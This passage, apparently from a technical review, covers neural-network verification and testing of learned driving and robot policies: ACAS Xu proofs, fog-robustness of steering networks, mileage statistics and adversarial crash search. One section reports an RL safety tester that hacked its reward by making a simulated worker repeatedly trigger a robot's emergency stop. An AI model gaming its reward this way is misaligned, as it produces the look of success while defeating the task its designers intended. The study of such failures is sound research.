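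The theorem does not rule out networks that are easier to check because of how engineers designed or trained them. Soltanalian mentions networks with few undecided units, networks whose output only rises as an input rises, and networks whose outputs are far from the unsafe set after training. A braking policy could plausibly have the second property, since a car that is closer to a pedestrian at the same speed should never brake less. If engineers build the network so that it never brakes less at a shorter distance or a higher speed, its weakest command in each box comes at the lowest speed and the longest distance. If that command meets the limit for the box, all the others do too, so engineers need to check only that corner.

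## Formal verification applied to learned controllers

Researchers have been proving properties of small neural-network controllers since 2017. The best-known examples are 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes in five numbers describing the situation, passes them through 300 ReLUs in six layers, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

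Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks when they introduced Reluplex. One such property might be that a network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Engineers can define that situation as ranges of the networks' five inputs, but they cannot define a pedestrian in a camera image this way.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, so there are 186 questions about whether a network satisfies a property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property holds in 139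 cases and fails in 47.

The 47 failures are real faults, since in each case a specific input makes a network break its rule. But each failure concerns a single decision, and the system keeps issuing new advice as the aircraft move, so the failures do not show that two aircraft would collide. They also do not show how often such inputs occur in flight.

A newer set of 50 problems uses 31 ACAS Xu networks. Judging by its name, it tests whether they are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. All 50 properties failed. A monotonic braking policy would be easy to check, but these results suggest that engineers have to build monotonicity in rather than expect it from ordinary training.

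### What the best verifiers can prove

These figures come from an annual competition in which the organisers run rival verifiers on the same problems, using computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems that year. The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets.

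The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, classifies photographs and has 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties, so a large number of weights does not always prevent a proof. However, each property covers only slightly altered versions of one photograph, and in some properties only a single pixel may change.

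Much smaller networks were harder to verify. Three networks that recognise traffic signs have between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights, and the best of them identifies 96% of German test signs correctly. Each of the 45 properties requires one of these networks to give the same answer under small changes to every pixel of a picture. No program proved any of them, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. The winner also proved only 123 of the 200 properties for two simplified vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each. The winner's developers had proposed this second set of problems and left out the easiest ones.

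Another set of problems partly avoids having to define a set of images by using a neural network to generate them. This network draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead from the vehicle's distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Engineers join the two into one network with five inputs, and can then check whether the estimate is accurate for every image the first network can draw within a given range of inputs. The competition's winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. These proofs cover only the images the first network can draw, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels and may not include the kind of scene that causes a crash.

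### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are software and have bugs. In the competition's main track, an unfinished program, Agate, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Seven other programs gave 180 such answers in total, one of them from the winner.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only when another program finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties. These proofs may be sound, but the set is a poor test of that, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed it, had removed the problems for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

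Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so two programs can run the same network and get slightly different outputs. A property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the chip in a car. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each verifier to produce a proof that can be checked separately, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

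### Finding all the unsafe inputs

Marzari and colleagues compare methods that try to map the whole region of unsafe inputs instead of finding a single counterexample. On a network for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called RF-ProVe mapped 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06% and only a probabilistic guarantee. Another, PREMAP, mapped 90.8% without error in 12.8 seconds.

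Engineers can use the approximate map to decide where to collect more training data. But nearly a tenth of the unsafe inputs lie outside the mapped region, so the map can't support a claim that the policy is safe everywhere else.

The comparison includes an exact result only for the aircraft network. Marzari and colleagues explain that exact methods do not scale to larger networks and often run out of memory. On the slowest of the other three tasks, PREMAP took 656 seconds to map 79% of the unsafe region. All the tests concern single decisions by fully connected ReLU networks with noisy sensors.

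### Proofs that cover several seconds

Marzari and colleagues find no standard set of problems for verifying reinforcement-learned policies over many steps. The nearest thing is probably a friendly competition described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 12 problems combines a small network with equations for the machine it controls. The results below are from CORA, one of the four programs that took part.

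In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead brakes, and a network with five layers of 20 units must keep a safe distance for five seconds. CORA took about three seconds to prove that it does. The problem is easier than it sounds, because the gap starts at 79 metres or more and the required distance is about 52 metres. By the problem's equations, a car that held its speed would lose only about 12 metres of the gap in that time and would also pass.

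A vertical collision-avoidance problem shows that a failed property does not always mean a faulty network. One aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above another and descending towards it. The networks advise the pilot whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with medium acceleration, CORA proves the property for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refutes it for 25.5 and 28.5.

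No network could have met the specification with the aircraft initially descending at 28.5 feet per second, because the problem limits the pilot's upward acceleration to a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the aircraft starts 133 feet above the other and pulls up at this rate immediately, it is 110 feet above after one second and 97 after two.

Two of the problems involve controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In one, a network with 512 units docks a spacecraft. Its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's over-approximation grew so much over the 40 seconds that the tool could not prove or disprove the requirements. The other, in which a robot has to drive around an obstacle, shows that training can make a policy much easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained on single states, as is usual, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one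 of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied verification to a task closer to real driving. At Western Michigan University, they trained four small networks to turn camera images into steering commands in the CARLA driving simulator. Each network chooses a steering angle five times a second while a separate controller holds the car at 20 miles per hour (8.9 metres per second).

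The study used two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road. For each road, it trained one network on clear-weather images only and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. All the networks learned by imitation. A larger teacher network for each road first learned from a path-following program, with DAgger to correct its mistakes, and the road's two smaller networks then learned to copy that teacher.

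To describe bad visibility mathematically, the researchers captured a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same camera position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The number s sets the strength of the fog, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for full fog. A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 in clear weather and 0.8 in full fog has a brightness of 0.505 at s = 0.41. Only s varies, although even the smallest networks take in 84 × 28 × 3 = 7,056 numbers. If all of those numbers could vary freely, the set of inputs would include countless pictures that no camera could take.

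A blend differs somewhat from thinner fog. Real fog of any density completely hides objects that are far enough away, but a blend at 0.41 always keeps at least 59% of the clear image's contrast. A half-strength "night" similarly mixes daylight with headlight beams.

### Turning the width of a lane into a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. A steering error of Δδ radians, held for T seconds at speed v, moves a car sideways by about

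v²T²Δδ / (2L),

where L is the distance between its front and rear axles, here 3.005 metres. With T set to 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668 metres if the error is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. This is the tolerance.

T represents how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose its value based on when cars on the highway began to leave their lane, which makes the agreement between proofs and drives on the highway weaker evidence. They kept the same value for the arterial road, so that road is the fairer test. The tolerance depends heavily on speed, and at 60 miles per hour the same formula would allow only about 0.09 degrees.

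At regular intervals along the route, the verifier calculates how far the disturbance can move the network's steering from its value on the clear image. It splits the disturbance's range into 16 short ranges and bounds the steering in each. The researchers then average the changes over the lap and compare the result with the tolerance. They first used the worst single image, but this rejected policies that drove well, because a brief change in steering hardly moves the car.

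A proof that a car's average steering error over a lap stays within tolerance does not prove that the car stays in its lane, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the car steers two degrees too far left for three seconds and, a minute later, two degrees too far right for three seconds, it has probably left its lane twice, but the two errors add nothing to the average.

The table compares the proofs with laps driven at full strength. It leaves out clear weather, where the change in steering is zero by definition.

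| Road | Training images | Condition | Farthest from lane centre (limit 0.67 m) | Within tolerance for every strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Proved |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Proved |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.26 m | Proved |
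| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 m | Proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not proved |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | Not proved |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 0.30 m | Not proved |
| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 0.67 m | Proved |

The proofs and the drives agree in 10 of the 12 cases, but not in the last two rows. The car used up its entire margin in low sun, where the proof succeeded, and stayed well inside it at night, where the proof failed. The proof covers only how much the disturbance changes the steering, not how well the network steers without it. This network had already strayed 0.40 metres from the centre in clear weather.

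### Worse in half a fog than in a full one

The most important result is that the network trained only on clear images of the arterial road had larger steering errors at some intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. In full fog, its average error was 0.69 of the tolerance, so it would have passed a check at full strength alone. At strength 0.41, the error was 1.01, just outside the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at strength 0.60.

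A thinner fog can cause a larger error because a network's output need not change steadily as the dial turns. Suppose the error, as a fraction of the tolerance, is

2.4 × ReLU(s) − 3.4 × ReLU(s − 0.5).

Up to s = 0.5, only the first unit is active, and the error rises to 1.2. Then the second unit becomes active, and the error falls to 0.7 in full fog. A tester who tests only clear weather and full fog sees errors of 0 and 0.7 and has no reason to suspect a larger error in between.

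This is a good argument for checking the whole range. But the researchers drove only at full strength, so the drives do not confirm the failures at intermediate strengths. The car left its lane on every lap in full fog and in full low sun, even though the calculated errors there were within the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these departures to the larger errors at intermediate strengths, but the car never encountered those strengths. More likely, the lap average hid errors that mattered, or the car drifted to positions that the captured images did not cover.

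The fog figure, 1.01, is also very close to the limit of 1. Because the calculated fraction is proportional to T², reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring it just below 1. The low-sun figure, 1.87, is more convincing, since T would have to fall to about 1.35 seconds to bring it within the tolerance.

### Two clean drives without a proof

The network trained on mixed images drove the arterial road successfully in fog and at night, but the proof failed for both conditions. This is because the proof allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at each of 133 places along the road, whereas it was constant throughout each drive.

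In a simplified example, a road has two places. At the first, the steering error is 1.4 times the tolerance in half fog and 0.4 times in full fog. At the second, it is 0.4 times in half fog and 1.4 times in full fog. A drive in uniform fog of either strength passes, with an average error of 0.9 times the tolerance. A drive with half fog at the first place and full fog at the second fails, with an average of 1.4 times.

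For the real network, the researchers found combinations that pushed the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 at night. These are true counterexamples, so a more precise verifier could not have proved the property either. Real fog does come in patches, but it is extremely unlikely that each patch would have exactly the density that pushes the steering furthest in the same direction. Engineers could reasonably ask for a weaker property that limits how quickly the strength changes along the road.

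Ghalan and colleagues exaggerate the proof's advantage over testing when they point out that ten strengths at each of 133 places make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. Because they take an average, the worst combination is the worst strength at each place, and running the network on 1,330 images would find it. The proof's real advantage is that it also covers the strengths between those ten, which testing can't do.

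They first tried to create fog with a standard formula instead of CARLA's renderer. The images looked similar, but the formula's fog changed the network's steering much more, so CARLA's fog may not predict the effect of real fog either. They also trained another 16 networks on mixed images for the arterial road, and none passed a stricter driving test. The successful drives may therefore depend partly on which network the training happened to produce.

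The study covers a small part of driving. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 units and control only the steering, and the car travels at a constant speed without traffic. The researchers left out rain because CARLA renders it with random movement, which a blend of two images cannot represent. None of the networks was trained by reinforcement learning, but this is the least serious limitation because the verifier needs only the finished weights.

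### Checking a policy without seeing its weights

All of these methods require access to the weights, which a company may refuse to give a regulator. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only recordings of the policy's behaviour. A regulator writes each rule in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measurements, and a program calculates how much each run obeys or breaks it. With a speed limit of 90 km/h, for example, a run's score is 90 minus its highest speed, so a car that reached 102 km/h scores −12.

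They tested the method on two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for the video game Mario Kart and one for a small wheeled robot. The designers used the scores to decide which rewards and penalties to change, then retrained the policies. The table shows the share of runs that obeyed each rule.

| Policy | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
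| Racing game | After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Racing game | Don't accelerate in a sharp turn until it levels out | 87% | 95% |
| Robot | End a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot | Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

Retraining made violations less frequent but not always less serious. The worst score on the track rule was −19 both before and after retraining, and the average violation of the rule about accelerating worsened from −1.56 to −2.13.

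Sakano and colleagues call this verification, but in the sense used here it is testing recorded runs against an exact specification. It proves nothing about other runs, and they say it does not address rare events. But it works for a network of any size, covers the closed loop, and can be used on a policy whose inner workings are secret. It needs reliable measurements of everything the rules mention, which are easier to get from a game than from a real street.

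### The distance to a network that drives on public roads

Companies publish little about the size of the networks in their cars. Waymo, for example, does not give the size of its student networks. An exact comparison with ACAS Xu is therefore not possible, but Gigaflow's policy allows a rough one. Although it takes no images and has driven only in simulation, it has about 6 million weights, roughly 460 times the 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

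The difference in inputs probably matters more. The Michigan car's single camera produces 921,600 numbers per image (640 × 480 × 3). The researchers cropped and shrank this to 7,056 for the smallest networks, then allowed only one number to vary. A driverless car has several cameras and has to interpret other people's movements over time. Verifiers can handle a network with many weights, such as VGG16, when the question is narrow enough, but nobody has reduced "drives safely through a city" to questions that narrow.

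Sasaki and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications, and that most work examines networks in isolation rather than as part of a moving machine. Manganaris and colleagues see a more basic conflict, because the complexity that makes learned robots useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, as the robot that CORA checked in 2.3 seconds shows. In image recognition, such training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained to give provably stable answers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One trained to withstand very slight pixel changes classifies 84% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier can prove the answer correct and stable for 66%. The same design trained to withstand changes four times as large classifies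 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Losing that much accuracy in recognising pedestrians would do more harm than the proofs could offset.

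## Road miles, simulation and the search for rare failures

Since nobody can prove that a network drives safely through a city, most of the evidence must come from watching it drive. The most direct method is to put cars on public roads and count miles and deaths. This requires no definition of a pedestrian or model of traffic, and it measures what passengers care about. But it takes a very long time because deaths per mile are rare, even with human drivers.

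### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has a probability r of being involved in a death in any one mile. It completes n miles without a death with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. Testers who want confidence C choose n so that a car with a death rate of r would have a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

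n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the distance is about three divided by the rate. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The result has hardly changed since. The US road safety agency NHTSA put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, which gives 272 million miles. Its early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), which gives 294 million. The full-year rate is the better benchmark because the first half of a year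 can be unusually safe. In 2025, the first half accounted for only 17,175 of 36,640 deaths.

A confidence of 95% means that if 20 companies each drove 275 million miles with cars exactly as deadly as human drivers, about one of them would have no deaths by luck. It does not mean that the cars are 95% likely to be safe. The calculation assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

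### Why showing an improvement takes far more

Driving 275 million miles without a death supports only the claim that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. To show that they are safer, testers have to distinguish two death rates that may be close. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over 1.1 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 12 people on average and the fleet about 10. Such counts vary randomly by roughly their square root, here about 3, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2.

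Over 11.3 billion miles, the expected numbers are 124 and 99. The difference is now 25 and the random variation about 10, so the difference is 2.5 times the variation. This is the ratio that Kalra and Paddock require. It limits the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5% and gives a fleet that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. Their formula is

n = r_new × (2.487 / (r_human − r_new))².

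The formula for the required mileage divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small improvements take an enormous number of miles to demonstrate. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100 cars. About 99 people would probably die before anyone could demonstrate even the 20% improvement.

Less serious events are more common and need fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

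| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, for 95% confidence | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The targets in the lower rows are easier to reach, but the results are harder to interpret. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so a company that records every scrape will look worse in comparison with human drivers. A low rate of minor crashes also doesn't guarantee a low death rate, since a car could park very well but be bad at detecting motorcycles at night.

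### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, so the test miles have to resemble the miles the car will drive later. Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers is an average over all American roads, weather and vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. A fleet that operates in a few cities should be compared with human-driven cars on the same streets.

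Local death rates also change quickly. Fox 32 Chicago reports that Illinois had 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2025 and 0.88 a year later. A fleet driving only in Illinois would have needed 270 million miles without a death at the 2025 rate and 340 million at the 2026 rate, even if its cars had not changed.

Failures also have to be independent. Human drivers mostly make their own mistakes, but every car in a fleet may run the same network, so they can all fail in the same situation. If a fault typically kills three people before the company finds it and stops the fleet, such faults occur a third as often as single deaths would at the same overall death rate. A clean record is then more likely to be luck, and the required distance triples to about 825 million miles.

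Learned drivers are least likely to meet the assumption that the software stays the same. Suppose a company releases a retrained network every 25 million miles and has no deaths in 275 million. That record combines the results of 11 different drivers. The newest version has driven only 25 million miles, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 12 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit 11 times the human rate.

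Adding up the miles of all 11 versions gives an upper limit on their average death rate, but the next passenger's risk depends on the current version. If ten perfect versions were followed by one that killed 12 people per 100 million miles, the combined record would still contain no deaths one time in 20. Engineers also can't argue that an update changed only the parking function, as they could with hand-written software, because retraining may change every weight.

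### How much old miles are worth

Ignoring the old miles would also be wrong, because the new version usually has the same sensors and brakes as the old one and has learned from much of the same data. One way to give the old miles partial credit is to multiply them by a weight between 0 and 1. With 250 million old miles and 25 million new ones, all without a death, a weight of 0.5 gives 150 million effective miles and an upper limit of 2 deaths per 100 million miles. A weight of 0.1 gives 50 million effective miles and an upper limit of 6. The conclusion depends largely on the weight, which can't be determined by counting miles.

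Engineers can gather evidence about w by running both versions on the old version's recorded trips. The old record is reasonable evidence about the new driver where the two choose nearly the same path, and engineers can test the situations where they differ. However, they can't tell from a recording what would have happened after the new version acted differently. The recordings also contain few emergencies, where a difference would matter most.

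In the Go experiments, after nine rounds of repair, KataGo still beat its earlier attackers but usually lost to one trained separately. Retraining can therefore preserve old repairs, but success against known faults was poor evidence about unknown ones.

Old tests are easier to reuse for a new version than old results are. If a company records every situation in which an earlier version failed, it can test each new version in all of them. This is a form of scenario-based testing, which *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes as judging cars on representative and dangerous situations as well as on total mileage. Finding the dangerous situations is the difficult part.

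### The curse of rarity

Most driving data contain very little information about dangerous events, because these events are so rare and traffic can vary in so many ways. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives this problem its name. Liu and Feng argue that the problem comes from the combination of rarity and the huge number of things that can vary. The shape of the distribution, which people in the industry usually describe as a "long tail" of strange events, is not essential to their argument.

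Rare events make learning noisy, as in the earlier example of overtaking accidents. Liu and Feng calculate the effect, assuming that ordinary driving adds only random noise to the algorithm's estimate of how to change the weights. They prove that if one moment in a million is critical, and critical moments contribute about as strongly as ordinary ones, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times higher than if the algorithm counted only the critical moments.

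The obvious remedy is to discard the ordinary moments, but that requires deciding which moments are critical. Liu and Feng warn in their longer 2022 preprint of the same title that crashes alone are not enough to train a driving network. It also needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, to learn which actions work.

The rarity of crashes also slows testing. To estimate a crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, testers need to see about (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, however rare crashes are. If one test in 6.3 million ends in a crash, they need about 190 million tests, and a car that is ten times safer would need about 1.9 billion.

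### Programs that look for crashes

Testers can search for failures in simulation instead of waiting for accidents. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso of the Stanford Center for AI Safety compares this to a video game in reverse, in which the player wins when the simulated car crashes. Testers don't need access to the driving model's weights. They can look for any failure, look for the most likely failures, or estimate the probability of failure. Corso considers the first aim too easy for city driving, because some bizarre situation will always cause a crash. He and his colleagues reviewed nine tools available at the time, and only two did more than look for any failure.

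Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures. Researchers used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems before Koren and colleagues applied it to cars in 2018. A program trained by reinforcement learning controls the simulated pedestrians and adds errors to the car's sensor readings. It earns reward for causing a collision and loses reward for every unlikely step, usually in proportion to −log p, where p is the step's probability. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable collision earns the most reward. A collision caused by two hesitant steps with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, which together have a probability of 0.02, would earn more than one caused by a single sprint with a probability of 0.001.

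Even a probable crash may be one that no driver could have avoided. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) object that pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions that Koren and colleagues' search found. The car in Koren and colleagues' study followed other vehicles using a simple rule-based system, so the study did not test a learned driver.

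Kuutti and colleagues tried to prevent crashes that weren't the tested policy's fault by limiting what the adversary could do. Their adversary drives the car in front on a straight motorway, and the policy under test follows it with a target gap of two seconds. A follower that hits the car in front is normally at fault. The adversary can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and must stay within a set speed range. Its reward is one divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so the reward rises as the gap shrinks.

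The researchers tested one policy trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement learning. Both had completed ten simulated hours of hand-designed tests, including emergency manoeuvres, without a crash. The imitation policy had looked safer in those tests because its gap never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the reinforcement-trained policy's gap fell to 1.1. When each policy was run against the adversaries for 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes, the adversaries caused 11,227 crashes with the imitation policy and 16 with the reinforcement-trained one.

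The crashes revealed that the imitation policy speeds up whenever the gap is longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead is braking. Suppose it is driving at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind a car that has slowed to 12 metres per second. The gap is 2.4 seconds, so the policy accelerates, even though it would hit the other car in less than five seconds at the current speeds. Adversaries learned to exploit this fault by slowing down, speeding up until the follower was chasing them, and then braking hard.

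This is a convincing fault, but the comparison with the hand-designed tests is less fair than it looks. Depending on the speed range, the adversaries took an average of 20 to 86 simulated hours to cause their first crash with the imitation policy, far longer than the ten-hour tests. The limits also make each movement of the lead car plausible but not the whole pattern, since few real drivers repeatedly speed up and brake for minutes at a time.

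### When the tester hacks its own reward

A testing program trained by reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same ways as a driving program trained by it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested a factory robot that carries parts among workers. They trained a program to control a simulated worker and make the robot hit him. They did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

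The worker earned 100 to 200 points for a collision and up to 1 point per time step for being close to the moving robot. At half a metre, the closeness reward was e^(−0.5), or about 0.6 points, so 165 time steps at that distance earned as much as the smallest collision reward. The program learned to make the worker step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, step away so that it restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues solved the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run.

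The repaired tester caused more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 comparisons, but many of its collisions were alike. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types. In one setup, where the robot overtook the worker, random behaviour produced seven types and the trained tester only five, so the trained tester missed at least two possible types.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

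None of these searches shows how often a car will crash on the road. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a search with a way to estimate the real rate. In the simulator, other vehicles behave as recorded drivers do most of the time. At selected moments, a trained network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, much more often than real drivers would. Importance sampling then gives each crash less weight to correct for this.

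For example, suppose a certain cut-in happens in one natural test in 10,000, and the simulator makes it happen in half of its tests. Each crash that follows a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated tests produce 50 such crashes, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. With cut-ins at their natural frequency, it would take about 100,000 tests to produce one such crash.

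The curse of rarity also affects training the dangerous traffic, because even hostile drivers rarely get a chance to cause a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the moments when no crash is close, join up the remaining ones and train only on them. This step, the "dense" part of the method, removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment on a three-lane motorway. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward made no progress on that task, while the dense version learned to cause crashes.

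In the basic two-lane experiment, natural traffic needed 190 million tests to reach the 30% precision described above. The trained traffic needed about 91,000, or 2,100 times fewer. The team also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the corrected rates from the trained traffic matched those results for each type and severity of crash. They then put a real car on two test tracks and fed it virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that natural traffic would have needed more than 20 million tests on each.

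The correction handles implausible crashes well. In the motorway experiment, three vehicles learned to surround the car and cause a collision together. Real drivers almost never do this, so such a collision would add almost nothing to the estimated crash rate. The method counts any contact, whether or not the car was to blame. That is appropriate for estimating a passenger's risk, but an engineer still has to work out which crashes the car could have prevented.

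The estimate can also be too low, because importance sampling works only if the trained traffic sometimes produces every kind of crash that natural traffic could. How the traffic is trained also matters. In one comparison, Feng and colleagues let the network being trained control the traffic it learned from, instead of keeping that traffic's behaviour fixed. A higher reward then no longer meant a more precise estimate, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. The team could see the error because they also had the result from natural traffic. A company testing a much safer car would not have that result, because the method is meant to avoid the tests that produce it.

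The team also tested a second driving model with traffic trained against the first, unchanged, and again got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster. This smaller finding may be the most useful one for a company that retrains often, because the company could rerun such a test on every release instead of arguing about how much miles driven by earlier releases still count. A release with a new kind of weakness might still need traffic trained to find it.

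### What simulation adds and assumes

In a fast, simple simulator, realism is a bigger obstacle than mileage. General Motors reports that Boxworld simulates 1,000 km per second of processor time. At that speed, 11 billion miles would take one processor about 205 days, or 200 processors about a day. But Boxworld has no puddles or potholes, so the resulting death rate might not match the rate on real roads.

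More driving in a simulator reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. Suppose a car would kill 1.5 people per 100 million real miles, 1.0 in situations that the simulator reproduces and 0.5 in situations that it lacks. With more simulated miles, the estimated rate would approach 1.0, which is below the human rate of 1.10, and testers would become very confident, wrongly, that the car was safer than human drivers. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can mislead developers in either direction, making a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

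Feng and colleagues' comparison has this limitation too. It shows that the accelerated tests agree with ordinary simulated traffic, but whether that traffic matches real roads depends on the recordings used to build it and on what the team chose to vary, mainly road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They left out weather, though they think the method could include it.

Simulators that learn from video can fill some of these gaps. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates the camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings a car would record. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or reroute the car in a recorded drive. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

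Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, all of which a fleet would encounter too rarely to learn from. The model can also simulate what might have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding, which a recording can't do. Because Genie 3 learned from general video, it may avoid some of the errors that a driving system could learn from Waymo's own logs.

A test in such a world is only informative if the car's network responds to generated images as it would to real ones, and the generated people and vehicles behave realistically. Images that look convincing are weak evidence of either. In the Michigan steering study, two kinds of artificial fog looked alike to people, but one changed the network's steering much more than the other. Waymo's announcement contains many videos but no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes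 matches its behaviour on the road. Waymo also acknowledges that long simulations are harder to keep stable, and describes a more efficient version of the model for them.

Engineers can check generated scenes of ordinary traffic against recordings, but they have almost nothing to check a generated tornado against. The simulator is therefore hardest to validate where it is most useful. Engineers can also instruct it to add an elephant to a scene, which may expose a fault, but they can't estimate a crash rate from such scenes without separate figures for how often cars meet elephants or other rare hazards.

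### When a search finds nothing

Before testers treat a simulated crash as evidence of a fault in the car, they have to check that it could happen on a real road and that a competent driver would have avoided it. If it passes both checks, a single crash proves that the car has a fault, however many miles it has driven safely. One such fault is that Kuutti and colleagues' imitation policy accelerates towards braking cars.

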